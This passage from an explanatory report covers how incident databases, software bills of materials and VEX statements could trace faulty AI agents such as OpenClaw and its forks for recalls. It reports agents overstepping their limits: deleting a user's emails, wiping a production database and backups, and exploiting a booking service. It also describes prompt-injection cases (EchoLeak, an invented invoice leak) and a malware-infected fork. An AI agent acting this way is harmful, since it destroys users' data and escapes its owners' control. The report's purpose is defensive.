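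The databases divide events into incidents differently. AIR's curators give a whole campaign one record. The AI Incident Database's editors may keep one record for the campaign and others for events within it, if both kinds are useful. Adding up records from the two databases would therefore count some harm twice.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles that cover the same event. In early December 2026, it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. According to Kumar and colleagues, its main categories are harm, severity, stakeholders and geography. The software's name appears in the title and in an AI-generated summary.

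The earliest OECD record of OpenClaw found in web searches, *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), is dated 30 January, the day of the final rename. It covers more than 1,800 installations that leaked data. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) covers a narrower set of events, and its *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) covers both several flaws and companies' decisions to ban the program.

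The incident with Yue's emails has its own OECD record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Five days later, the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) apparently covered the deletion again, along with malicious add-ons. The add-ons appear again in April, in the OECD's *Global Security Risks and Attacks Linked to OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The AI Incident Database lists the emails and the add-ons as two separate incidents. According to the OECD's summary, the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's title describes only an attempt.

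Searches for the three names turned up OECD records, but none had Clawdbot or Moltbot in its title. The monitor's own search tool might find the older names in the articles.

Searching by model name can also group different kinds of failure. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor. The gym incident involved the same model in OpenClaw, so a search for the model would find both. But the PocketOS agent misinterpreted a routine task, while the gym agent exploited flaws in a booking service. The shared model is a reason to test other agents that use it, but it isn't evidence that they share a fault.

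| Information | AIR | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Own field | Developer field | Title or summary |
| Product | Probably the target field | Implicated systems | Title or summary |
| Version | No published field | No main field | Summary at best |
| Model | No published field | Implicated systems | Title or summary |
| CVE number | Optional link | No main field | Summary at best |
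| Former name | No published field | Alias after a merge | Summary at best |
| Parent project | No published field | Possible as a relationship | Summary at best |

The OECD has also published a common reporting framework, which countries can adapt to their own laws and policies. This makes the framework easier to adopt, but an agent would be traceable across borders only if each country kept the same fields for identifying the software.

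### What researchers want recorded

Ezell and colleagues found that existing public databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information needed to establish why an agent failed. They want every report to give the exact model and system version, partly so that investigators can group incidents caused by the same system. Reports would also name each tool and its version. Developers would keep fuller logs and a history of changes, and share them with investigators on request.

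Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements for security incidents. They add records of what the agent read and wrote, who delegated the task to it, and how much autonomy it had by design and in practice. Some of these items identify the software, but most help reconstruct what it did.

| Identifies the software | Reconstructs the event |
|---|---|
| Model and its exact version | User's request and other messages |
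| Agent framework and its version | Reasoning text that the model produced |
| Tools and their versions | Tool calls, with inputs and responses |
| Communication protocols and their versions | Data read and written |
| Changes since the previous version | Permissions used and who delegated the task |

The 17 elements include tool versions but have no separate entry for the model or the agent framework's version. The paper's text mentions code and software dependencies, but a reporter who filled in only the listed elements could describe the attack in detail and still leave other owners unsure whether they had the same program.

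An incident record can identify an agent without explaining why it failed. EchoLeak, for example, is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a CVE number. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues note that the public accounts don't establish whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. Another developer would need to know this to judge whether a similar agent has the same weakness.

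### A record that survives a rename, a fork and a model swap

The following invented record shows how an incident could still be found. Ledgerhand, the accounting firm's fork of Mailhand, receives an email with hidden instructions and sends 40 client invoices to a stranger. The model, Quill, is also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | 9 March: agent sent 40 invoices to a stranger |
| Installed product | Ledgerhand 2.3, with the hash of its package |
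| Parent | Mailhand 1.4, copied after commit B |
| Names of the parent | Mailhand until 2 February, then Postwright |
| Model | Quill, version of 10 February, reached through the alias "quill-latest" |
| Tools and settings | Email tool 3.1; harmless commands allowed without asking |
| Fault | F-12: permission check examines only the first command on a line |
| Products with the fault | Mailhand 1.4 and Ledgerhand 2.3, confirmed by tests |
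| Products without it | Postwright 1.5, confirmed by a test |
| Not yet checked | Brindle 7.0, a repackaged Mailhand |

Someone who knows only the name Postwright can find the record through the parent's two names. The dates also help readers match old articles to the record, since a story from January will use the name Mailhand.

Suppose another company later forks Ledgerhand as Taxhand. The record can't list a fork that nobody has reported, but Taxhand's developers can search their code's history for the commits in the record and find commit B. If they received the code without its history, they can still read the description of the fault and test for it.

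Switching Ledgerhand to another model doesn't remove the connection, because F-12 is a fault in the permission check. If investigators found that Quill was also unusually likely to follow hidden instructions, they could add a second fault and attach it to the model's dated version. Owners of unrelated agents that used Quill could then find the record too.

Giving the fault its own number also settles when to merge records. If Brindle later sends out someone's tax return in the same way, that new event needs its own incident record, but both records can link to F-12. Editors then only have to decide whether Brindle and Ledgerhand have the same fault, not whether they are the same system. A CVE record, when one exists, can largely serve the same purpose, but many faults in how agents behave never get one.

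### Missing versions, private logs and forks without the fault

Reporters often don't know which version they were running, especially if they used a hosted service. Drug safety databases have a similar gap when reports arrive without a lot number. A record should therefore accept "unknown" and allow later corrections, so that people don't have to guess. The event's date can rule out versions released afterwards, but not older ones, because the owner may not have updated. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to share diagnostic information voluntarily, as many programs already do after a crash. An agent could automatically include the versions of its framework, model and tools in that information.

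The request has to come soon, before the records are deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored none. European law requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to discover an attack that built up gradually.

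Logs can contain passwords, private messages and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues write that an attacker could provoke an incident to force a competitor to disclose confidential information. They distinguish the evidence an organisation keeps from the part it publishes. With that distinction, privacy is a weaker objection to tracing an agent than to reconstructing an incident, because the version numbers and hashes used for tracing are short and usually contain no personal data.

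Some identifying details are still sensitive. If only one accounting firm uses Ledgerhand, a fork of Mailhand, publishing the fork's name would reveal the firm as the victim. The database could publish Mailhand's name, the commit and the fault, and withhold Ledgerhand's name until another organisation runs the fork. Removing all the product details would protect the firm but leave everyone else with the faulty check without a warning.

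Listing every fork could damage projects that don't have the fault, and the false alarms in Lefeuvre and colleagues' fork study showed that this risk is serious. A record should therefore keep ancestry separate from test results, as the example does for Brindle. It should also show who tested each product and when, because a later release may differ.

Developers also need a way to challenge an entry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells agent-security products, which is a conflict of interest when its staff decide how to classify other companies' failures. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it wasn't operating when they froze the data in September 2026.

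## Listing an agent's parts in a software bill of materials

An investigator writing an incident record for Ledgerhand, the invented accounting firm's fork of Mailhand, needs to know the fork's parent, tools and model. The firm knew most of this when it built the program and could have recorded it then in a software bill of materials (SBOM). CISA names two widely used SBOM formats: CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

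Suppose the firm copied Mailhand 1.4 after commit B, renamed it and has now reached Ledgerhand 2.3. Along the way it added two tools. An invoice matcher comes as a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that the agent loads when it needs them. A tax-code lookup runs on another company's MCP server. Ledgerhand also uses Quill, a model that its maker, Inkwell, offers only as an online service. Inkwell made Quill by training an open model called Reed further. Leaving out the ordinary packages, which could number in the hundreds, the SBOM needs six entries:

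| Entry | Part | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ledgerhand 2.3 | The product |
| 2 | Mailhand 1.4 | Ancestor of Ledgerhand |
| 3 | Invoice matcher | Tool inside Ledgerhand |
| 4 | Tax-code lookup | Tool on an outside server |
| 5 | Quill | Model on an outside server |
| 6 | Reed | Ancestor of Quill |

### The product and its identifiers

Entry 1 gives Ledgerhand's name, version and producer, along with identifiers that a search program can look up.

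A *package URL* consists of a registry type, a name and a version, sometimes with the publisher before the name. Mailhand 1.4 on npm would be `pkg:npm/mailhand@1.4.0`. Ledgerhand isn't in any public registry, so the firm would have to write something like `pkg:generic/ledgerhand@2.3.0`, which no vulnerability database contains.

The NVD identifies products by *CPE names* (Common Platform Enumeration). Mailhand's might be `cpe:2.3:a:mailhand:mailhand:1.4.0:*:*:*:*:node.js:*:*`. The "a" stands for application, and the vendor, product and version follow. An asterisk means any value. NIST keeps the official dictionary of these names. The firm could make one up for Ledgerhand, but nobody else would know to search for it.

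A *file hash* made with the common SHA-256 procedure is a string of 64 hexadecimal digits. The firm would compute it from Ledgerhand's finished package.

A *Software Heritage identifier* (SWHID) is also a hash, but it can refer to a single file, a directory, a commit, a release or a snapshot of a whole repository. It starts with `swh:1:`, followed by a code such as `cnt` for a file's contents or `rev` for a commit, and then 40 hexadecimal digits. For a Git commit, these digits are normally Git's own hash, so anyone with Mailhand's history can write the SWHID of commit B. The SWHID of a file's contents doesn't depend on the file's name or location.

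The four changes that produced Ledgerhand affect these identifiers differently:

| Identifier | Copying Mailhand | Renaming it | Adding the tools | Connecting Quill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package URL | Same | Different | Same until the version changes | Same |
| CPE name | Same | Different | Same until the version changes | Same |
| SHA-256 of the package | Same | Different | Different if the package includes them | Same if the setting is outside the package |
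| SWHID of commit B | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| SWHID of the permission-check file | Same | Same unless the file contains the name | Same unless the firm edits the file | Same |

Commit B keeps its SWHID because later commits don't alter earlier ones, but this only helps if the firm kept the history or noted where it copied the code. The SWHID of the permission-check file is useful even without the history. The repair changes that file, so a product whose copy has the old SWHID still contains the faulty version. But the SWHID is a hash, so any other edit to the file changes it too.

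CISA recommends package URLs and CPE names, which no longer link Ledgerhand to Mailhand after the rename. Commit hashes and SWHIDs would still link the two, but CISA makes them optional. If a component has several identifiers, CISA wants the SBOM's author to include them all.

None of the identifiers in the table reliably changes when the firm connects another model, so the model needs its own entry.

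### The ancestor

Entry 2 links Ledgerhand to Mailhand. CycloneDX has had fields for this, called a component's pedigree, since March 2019, according to CycloneDX's release history. CycloneDX's *Pedigree* recommends them for forked, repackaged and modified components. The firm could fill them in like this:

| Pedigree field | What it holds | Entry for Ledgerhand 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors | Components it comes from | Mailhand 1.4, with the SWHID of commit B |
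| Descendants | Components that come from it | Taxhand 1.0, if the firm knows about it |
| Variants | Near-copies of uncertain origin | None |
| Commits | Changes that set it apart from its ancestor | D and E |
| Patches | Changes, with the problems they resolve | None for the permission check |

The ancestors field is the most useful for a recall because the firm knows where it got the code. According to the schema text in AppThreat's documentation, the descendants field can list "all forks (and their forks)", but Mailhand's developers can't list forks they don't know about.

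The variants field covers cases where an investigator finds nearly identical code in two products but can't tell how the products are related. According to MetaCPAN's copy of the schema text, one may come from the other, or both may come from a common ancestor. Someone who found Mailhand's code in an unlabelled product could use the field to record the similarity without guessing at the relationship.

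If the firm copies Mailhand's repair into Ledgerhand 2.4, it can add a patch of type "backport", with the changed lines and the CVE number of the vulnerability it fixes. CycloneDX gives an example of such an entry for a fork that has the same name and version number as the original and differs only in its publisher. Without the pedigree, someone searching could easily confuse the two.

SPDX records ancestry as relationships between entries. In SPDX 3.0, the firm would write that Ledgerhand is `descendantOf` Mailhand. The opposite relationship is `ancestorOf`. `hasVariant` and `patchedBy` roughly match CycloneDX's variants and patches. Each relationship is a separate entry with its own author, so outsiders could publish the link if the firm didn't. Lefeuvre and colleagues, who traced forks through shared commits, are one example of such outsiders.

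Both formats are about to change. The latest version in CycloneDX's release history is 1.7, from October 2025. Erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the documentation of a programming library, shows that this version keeps the pedigree fields. Version 2.0 was due in autumn 2026, and CycloneDX expected the standards body Ecma International to approve it in December. SPDX (2026) released a test version of 3.1 in January, but SPDX's *News & Announcements* page listed no final release by 12 October.

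CISA's draft *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), released for public comment, would have required a pedigree for all forked software and all software with backported fixes. The final version of July 2026 dropped this requirement and addresses local forks and copied code only in a footnote. It defines a dependency as a component that another needs to operate, which CISA says limits the field to the minimum needed for assessing risks. The firm could therefore leave Mailhand out of Ledgerhand's SBOM and probably still meet the minimum.

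The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's May 2026 guidance for AI systems kept almost the same wording as CISA's draft, including the statement that an SBOM can document forked software this way. CISA published the guidance with the agencies of Germany, France, Italy, Britain, Canada and Japan. It supplements the general minimum, so a supplier of an AI agent who follows both would still list the ancestor. Both documents are voluntary.

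### The two tools

The invoice matcher in entry 3 is a set of files, so the firm can treat it much like a package. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a CycloneDX-compatible list that gives each skill's name, version, content hash, permissions, dependencies and known vulnerabilities. If someone found a malicious instruction in the matcher, the matcher's hash would identify every other agent with exactly the same copy, whatever the agent was called.

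The tax-code lookup in entry 4 is harder to list because the firm has no copy of the server's code. The server sends the agent a description of each tool, which the model reads when deciding what to do. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore proposes listing the tools' names, descriptions and parameters as well as the package. The server's owner could change a description without changing the package version, but if the SBOM contained a hash of the descriptions, the firm could recompute it each day and detect the change. The firm would still miss a change in how the server behaves if the descriptions stayed the same.

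A list of tools also doesn't show what the agent may do with them. The invoice matcher is much more dangerous if the agent can pay the invoices too. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a program that reads an agent's source code and works out which agents can call which tools, what those tools can reach and which checks protect important actions. *AgentRiskBOM* covers the authority that someone has declared for a deployed agent. The declared authority could differ from what the code allows, as it would in Mailhand's case. The firm would declare that the agent asks before running any risky command, but the code doesn't always make it ask.

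The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including an AI system's autonomy in its list of elements, because this would help people judge how much damage a compromised agent could do. It left autonomy out, noting that countries may deal with it differently, for example through safety rules. Suppliers can still record autonomy in SPDX 3.0, which has an `autonomyType` field. The G7 list includes the tools that an AI system uses, but it has no element for standing instructions or stored memory.

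### A model behind an online service

Entries 5 and 6 describe Quill and its parent, Reed. CycloneDX has supported AI models since version 1.5, released in June 2023, and SPDX has an AI profile with a class called `AIPackage`. OMG's draft *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0* makes the version, download location and package URL fields of that class optional, so a bill of materials can describe a model that nobody can download.

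| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Quill itself | Component of the type "machine-learning-model" | `AIPackage` |
| Inkwell, its supplier | Supplier and manufacturer fields | `suppliedBy` and `originatedBy` |
| Reed, its parent | Ancestors field | `descendantOf` relationship |
| Inkwell's online service | Separate service entry | No service profile until version 3.1 |

According to CycloneDX, a service entry can hold the service's web address, whether it requires a login, and what kinds of data it receives and sends. For Quill, the firm could record Inkwell's address and that Ledgerhand sends it clients' emails. The firm should also record the model's dated version, not only an alias such as "quill-latest".

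The firm can't compute a hash of Quill's weights, so under the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance it should enter "unknown". CISA distinguishes what an SBOM's author doesn't know from what the author is withholding. This distinction is lost along the supply chain. Inkwell knows that Quill comes from Reed and may be keeping that secret, but the firm can only report that it doesn't know Quill's origin. If researchers found a hidden fault in Reed, a search of SBOMs for Reed would miss Ledgerhand.

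CISA also wants one producer for each component, while the G7 allows several, such as the company that first trained a model and another that trained it further. Listing both companies credits them but doesn't show whose model came first. The G7 puts a model's ancestry in the description, where an author may write it as ordinary prose. A program can more easily follow a separate entry for Reed that links to Quill as its ancestor.

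An SBOM can also go out of date. CISA wants a new one for each new build or release of a program, but Inkwell can replace Quill without the firm building anything. The G7 guidance comes closer to solving this, since its timestamp for the whole AI system covers model updates, but the firm would still need Inkwell to announce each update.

### Whether a listed flaw matters: VEX statements

The SBOM would now show that Ledgerhand 2.3 contains Mailhand's code, but it can't show whether an attacker could exploit the flaw there. Suppliers can report this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which gives the status of one vulnerability in one or more versions of a product. The four statuses in SPDX's security profile are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation.

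For Mailhand's faulty permission check, the firm would mark Ledgerhand 2.3 as affected and tell users to install 2.4, which it would mark as fixed. Suppose a charity has also forked Mailhand 1.4, named the fork Givehand, and removed the tool that runs commands. Givehand still contains the faulty check, but no command reaches it. The charity could mark Givehand as not affected and give this as the reason.

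VEX can save a lot of work. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that attackers can't exploit about 95% of the vulnerabilities found in the components on an SBOM. Even if the true figure is much lower, running a recall without VEX would produce many needless warnings.

But a "not affected" statement is less dependable for an agent than for ordinary software. The charity's statement becomes false for any owner who installs an add-on that runs commands, and the charity may never learn of it. Adding the condition "unless the owner installs an add-on that runs commands" would make the statement safer. VEX also covers only vulnerabilities that already have an identifier.

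Wrongly marking a product "affected" leads to an unnecessary update, while wrongly marking it "not affected" leaves a faulty product out of the recall. Today users often have to take the supplier's word for it. In version 2.0, CycloneDX plans to attach the evidence, method, level of confidence and author's name to each statement. A supplier and an independent tester who disagreed could both record their conclusions in the same document.

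### A recall query

Suppose a cybersecurity agency has collected the SBOMs of many products. It wants to find every product that descends from commit A, which introduced Mailhand's faulty check, and lacks commit C, which repaired it. The search could work like this:

1. Use Mailhand's Git history to list every commit and release that includes A but not C. The list contains B and Mailhand 1.4. This step is necessary because an SBOM will rarely mention A itself.
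2. Find every product that lists one of these as a component or ancestor.
3. Find every product that lists one of the products from step 2 in the same way, and repeat until no new ones turn up.
4. Set aside products that have C in their history, or a patch that resolves Mailhand's CVE number. Do the same for descendants of a repaired version.
5. Apply the VEX statements, and mark the products with missing information as unknown.

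The results might look like this:

| Product | Relevant SBOM data | Result | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgerhand 2.3 | Ancestor: Mailhand 1.4 | Affected | Faulty |
| Ledgerhand 2.4 | Same ancestor, patch for the CVE | Repaired | Repaired |
| Taxhand 1.0 | Ancestor: Ledgerhand 2.3 | Affected | Faulty |
| Givehand 1.2 | Ancestor: Mailhand 1.4, VEX "not affected" | Not affected | Safe unless the owner adds a command tool |
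| Brindle 7.0 | No ancestor listed | Not found | Faulty |

The search misses Brindle, a repackaged Mailhand, because the reseller left the ancestors field empty. An empty field could mean that the reseller wrote the program from scratch or that nobody filled it in. CISA's rule about marking unknown information would help, but it applies only to the data fields on CISA's list, which no longer includes ancestry. An agency that treats every empty field as "no ancestor" will miss products like Brindle, but treating them all as "unknown" may mean checking thousands of unrelated programs.

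A missing parent record in the middle of a chain of forks is worse than one at the end, because it also cuts off the later forks from the original. Taxhand's SBOM lists Ledgerhand but not Mailhand, so tracing Taxhand back to Mailhand requires Ledgerhand's SBOM. If each developer independently records the parent 80% of the time, a chain of three forks can be traced back to the original only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

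The search can also flag programs that have already been repaired. If the firm wrote its own repair for Ledgerhand 2.4 and forgot to add it to the patches field, the agency would count 2.4 as affected. A missing patch entry is therefore a reason to ask the developer or test the program. A wrong entry is worse, because a firm that listed the patch but applied it incorrectly would drop out of the recall. A digital signature on the SBOM wouldn't prevent this, since it proves who wrote the document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the repair works.

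Names still matter in step 2. An SBOM might list the ancestor as Postwright, Mailhand's later name, or give no version at all. Commit B's SWHID would identify the code in either case. Without the SWHID, someone has to know about the rename, just as someone had to connect clawdbot with openclaw when scanners looked for the flaw.

No agency has a collection of SBOMs for agents in general. CISA allows suppliers to limit who sees an SBOM, and CycloneDX acknowledges that delivering SBOMs to every organization in a supply chain "has still never been carried out on a large scale". CycloneDX proposes the Transparency Exchange API, which would let one organization's software request another's SBOMs or information about a single vulnerability. An agency could then query suppliers without holding all their SBOMs.

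Even a perfect search would identify only products, because an SBOM doesn't list a supplier's customers. The accounting firm would still have to find out who had installed Ledgerhand 2.3 and whether they had moved to 2.4.

### How complete the records are

Public data on AI models suggests that many SBOMs would have gaps. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2.9 million model records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They used OWASP's generator to make an SBOM for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. All the required fields had content, but the fields specific to AI, such as limitations and intended use, were often weak or empty.

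The required fields were complete, but they contain only the minimum structure that identifies a model. The researchers deliberately left blank anything that a model's page lacked. They measured whether information was present, not whether it was true, and they tested generated SBOMs rather than ones that suppliers had written. They also left out rarely downloaded models, so the result is weak evidence about the private or obscure copies that are hardest to trace.

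*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked at 1,922,385 models on the same site. Of these, 29.6% had a tag naming the model they came from, and 7.1% had their training data identified. Some of the untagged models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but a missing tag doesn't show whether a model is one of these. A search that relied on the tag would stop at every model without one.

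Missing labels also distort the ancestry that is visible. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compared model histories before and after a program filled in missing labels. Seven patterns of descent were replaced by longer ones, because the new labels revealed earlier steps such as a merger of two models. The most common pattern, further training alone, rose from 39% to 57%. The completed histories depend on the program's guesses, so people running a recall could use them to choose which models to test, but not to declare a model faulty.

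There is less evidence about hidden copies of ordinary code. RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), a recorded conversation, mentions 360,000 packages in Maven, a registry for Java software, that contain vulnerable code nobody disclosed. One guest's company sponsored the conversation, so the figure needs an independent check. If it is roughly right, many SBOMs that list every package by name still omit vulnerable code inside those packages.

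### What the agent chooses while it runs

The firm writes Ledgerhand's SBOM before anyone uses the program. An owner may later add a skill, edit the standing instructions or connect another model, and the agent may choose among several tools for each task. According to LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act*, speakers at the Open Source Summit in Prague argued that generative AI had already made the SBOM checks in European law obsolete.

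That goes too far for Mailhand's fault, which is in the code whatever the agent chooses. An ordinary SBOM with an ancestor entry would be enough to find it. The objection is much stronger for a fault in an add-on, an instruction or a model, because these may be entirely different for two owners of Ledgerhand 2.3.

*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a record for each run of an agent that would show which skills were available, which the agent selected and activated, which someone had excluded, and the version of each. The record for 9 March, for example, could show that Ledgerhand had both the invoice matcher and an owner's own skill available but activated only the matcher. An investigator could then rule out the owner's skill as a direct cause of that day's incident.

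Keeping such records costs money because somebody has to match up information from several places. *Harnessing Agent Skills* describes a way to assemble the record afterwards from existing logs, if the logs share identifiers for the run and the skill. This is cheaper, but it fails if the owner has deleted the logs or never kept them.

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses runtime data to decide whether a vulnerability matters. The system combines the SBOM with what the agent ran and the rules that limited it, then writes a signed VEX statement. It produced up to 42% fewer false alarms than matching components to known vulnerabilities. Adding the AI-specific parts changed the verdict in 31% of the cases that involved them. The paper also reports that the system tracked what programs use while running better than established tools did. Radanliev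 and colleagues tested it on artificial workloads with 50 to 5,000 components and present the results as evidence that the method is feasible, not as a measure of its accuracy in real companies.

If the invoice matcher proves malicious, Ledgerhand's owner needs a warning even if the runtime record shows that the agent has never activated it, because the agent could do so later. If the record shows that Ledgerhand did activate it, the owner should also look for stolen data or unauthorised payments. The list of installed parts determines which owners get the warning, and the runtime record helps those owners decide what to check first.

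The runtime record must also be trustworthy. CycloneDX plans to list an agent's declared behavior separately from its observed behavior in version 2.0. Declared behavior includes the tools the agent may call and when a person must approve an action. The agent could write the record of observed behavior itself, and a test program or an independent assessor could then verify it. That check is essential after an attack, because whoever controls the agent may also control what it writes. A log kept by separate software that the agent can't access would be better evidence.

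## A compromised OpenClaw copy: reaching software already installed

An SBOM can show that a product contains a faulty part, but not who has installed the product. On 31 March 2026, security companies warned that versions of the npm package @shadanai/openclaw contained malware. They published its exact name and version numbers within a day, but none had a list of who had installed it.

### How the malware got into the package

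The malware came from an attack on axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests that has about 100 million downloads a week. The attacker tricked a maintainer, took over their npm account and published two malicious versions. Amazon Web Services attributes the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

Both versions depended on another package, plain-crypto-js. When npm installed that package, a script ran automatically and downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer. Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) reports that the company's scanner flagged plain-crypto-js six minutes after the malicious version appeared. The scanner flagged it about 15 minutes before the first malicious version of axios was published. But Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* reports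 that npm didn't remove the axios versions until about 03:15 UTC, almost three hours after the first one appeared.

Socket found a copy of plain-crypto-js deep inside versions 2026.3.31-1 and 2026.3.31-2 of @shadanai/openclaw, which it identifies as a fork of OpenClaw. *Cross-Platform Threat* (Satou, 2026) and Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package* also list 2026.3.28-2 and 2026.3.28-3. The fork's version numbers aren't reliable dates (2026.4.11 came out on 16 April), so those two versions may not be older than the attack, even though their numbers suggest they are.

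The infection was probably an accident. Socket thinks someone built the fork while the malicious axios was the newest version, so the build picked up the malware automatically. The same thing apparently happened to another package, @qqbrowser/openclaw-qbot, which contained the malicious axios itself. But a publisher who wanted to spread the trojan could have included the same files, so the files alone don't prove it was an accident. npm's publication times could help, because a version published before 00:21 UTC on 31 March couldn't have got the malware from axios.

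Whether the publisher is innocent affects how a recall would work. An innocent publisher can warn users and release a clean version. Nobody could expect such help from the publisher of @openclaw-ai/openclawai, a package that posed as an OpenClaw installer and stole passwords. *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026) described that package three weeks earlier.

### Four versions or the whole package

Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting @shadanai/openclaw package* (2026), published on 31 March, lists the four versions, while GitLab's *GMS-2026-68* (2026), published the same day, tells users to treat the whole package as malicious and remove it. Snyk shows no CVE number for the problem, so a search of CVE records wouldn't find it.

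The package was still on npm in mid-May. Snyk's *@shadanai/openclaw* listed 21 versions at that time, the newest from 15 May, and marked only the original four as malicious. A user with the newest version would therefore have to remove it under GitLab's advisory but could keep it under Snyk's. It is unclear whether npm had deleted the four infected versions. The advisories give no download figures, and a total for the package wouldn't show how many people had downloaded those four.

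OSV then published a separate warning, *MAL-2026-4441* (2026), on 19 May, based on a report from Amazon's automated scanner. It eventually covered three of the fork's May versions. The warning described an installer that changed the agent's settings so that web pages on the publisher's own sites could give the agent commands, but it didn't mention the trojan.

OSV withdrew this record on 26 May. Socket's *Security News* (2026) reported that OSV had withdrawn 157 malware reports as automated false positives, and this was probably one of them. But on 28 May the hosts of a podcast from OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, said that some of the 157 reports were of real malware and that Amazon had begun restoring them. The withdrawal therefore doesn't establish that the settings were absent or harmless, and someone would have to inspect the package to find out.

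### What each organisation can do

A recall of the fork would have five steps. The table shows what five kinds of organisation could contribute to each.

| Step | Package registry (npm) | Code host (GitHub) | Upstream project (OpenClaw) | Model provider | Internet scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new downloads | Remove the versions | Close the source repository | Warn people not to install the fork | Nothing | Nothing |
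| Find existing copies | Check download logs | Search public projects that list the package | Check for copies that contact its servers | Look for requests that name the agent | Find copies that answer from the internet |
| Reach the operators | Show a notice at the next installation | Alert the owners of those projects | Publish a warning | Email account holders | Tell the hosting company |
| Repair or disable | Offer a clean version | Propose an update to those projects | Help users move to OpenClaw | Suspend an account's access | Nothing |
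| Confirm | See downloads of the clean version | See whether those projects have updated | See the version, if copies report it | See whether requests continue | See whether the copy still answers |

Only the registry can reliably stop new downloads. npm removed the malicious axios versions and replaced plain-crypto-js with a harmless placeholder, but this didn't clean the fork, which contained its own copy. Closing the fork's repository on GitHub would leave the npm package available. OpenClaw's developers don't control packages that others publish.

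Finding existing copies became harder once npm removed the malicious versions. *The Hidden Blast Radius of the Axios Compromise* (Nassri, 2026) explains that reinstalling a program now installs a clean copy, even if the earlier installation was infected. npm keeps no public record of which versions it would have installed together at a given hour, so investigators need the computer's own records from that night, such as build logs, network logs or a lockfile, which lists the exact versions a project uses.

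Some agent tools leave no lockfile. People often start MCP servers with npx, a command that downloads a tool and runs it immediately. Even if the user asks for an exact version of the tool, npx may download the newest versions of the tool's components. Many of the MCP servers in Nassri's sample, including exa-mcp-server and firecrawl-mcp, would have accepted the malicious axios.

The trojan's installer also hid evidence of the attack by deleting itself and changing plain-crypto-js to look like an older, clean version. The leftover plain-crypto-js folder is still a useful clue because the genuine axios doesn't use that package.

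Security software already running on a computer could catch the attack as it happened. Tenable cites a monitoring tool that detected contact with the attacker's server in more than 12,000 projects. United Nations University's *when trust becomes a weapon* reports that Huntress, another security company, found at least 135 affected computers among its partners. Both figures cover the whole axios attack but exclude computers that weren't running the relevant company's software. ThreatBook, a third company, saw malicious code run while people were installing OpenClaw, so a recall limited to the fork's name might miss people who had installed the original.

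Reaching the operators requires contact details. A registry's logs mostly contain network addresses, and many people download packages without logging in. Model providers have their customers' email addresses, but they may not know which agent a customer uses. The fork could have made this worse because, according to OSV's withdrawn record, its installer gave every user the publisher's access keys for two model services. Those services would have treated many installations as one customer and sent any warning to the publisher.

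Repairing an infected computer takes more than updating the fork. In its standard malware warning, which appears in OSV's *MAL 2026 6582* (2026) for another package, GitHub tells users to replace all passwords and keys from a different computer and warns that removing the package may not remove everything the attacker installed. Satou recommends wiping the machine. On Windows, the trojan downloaded itself again each time the user logged in. If a model provider suspended the owner's account, that would stop the agent but not the trojan, and would cut off any other programs that used the account.

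None of the five organisations can confirm that the trojan is gone, so the owner, or someone else with access to the computer, has to check. Carmakers can calculate what share of recalled cars dealers have repaired, but nobody even knows how many installations of the fork there are.

### Counting exposed installations

Internet scanners can find some OpenClaw installations without the owners' help. They contact addresses across the internet and look for a reply that matches OpenClaw's control page. This works only if the owner has made the page reachable from outside, which it isn't by default.

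On 31 January 2026, *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet scanning company Censys, reported 21,639 exposed installations. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". OpenClaw had received its final name only the day before, so the search probably missed few copies. The same search a month later would have missed most new copies.

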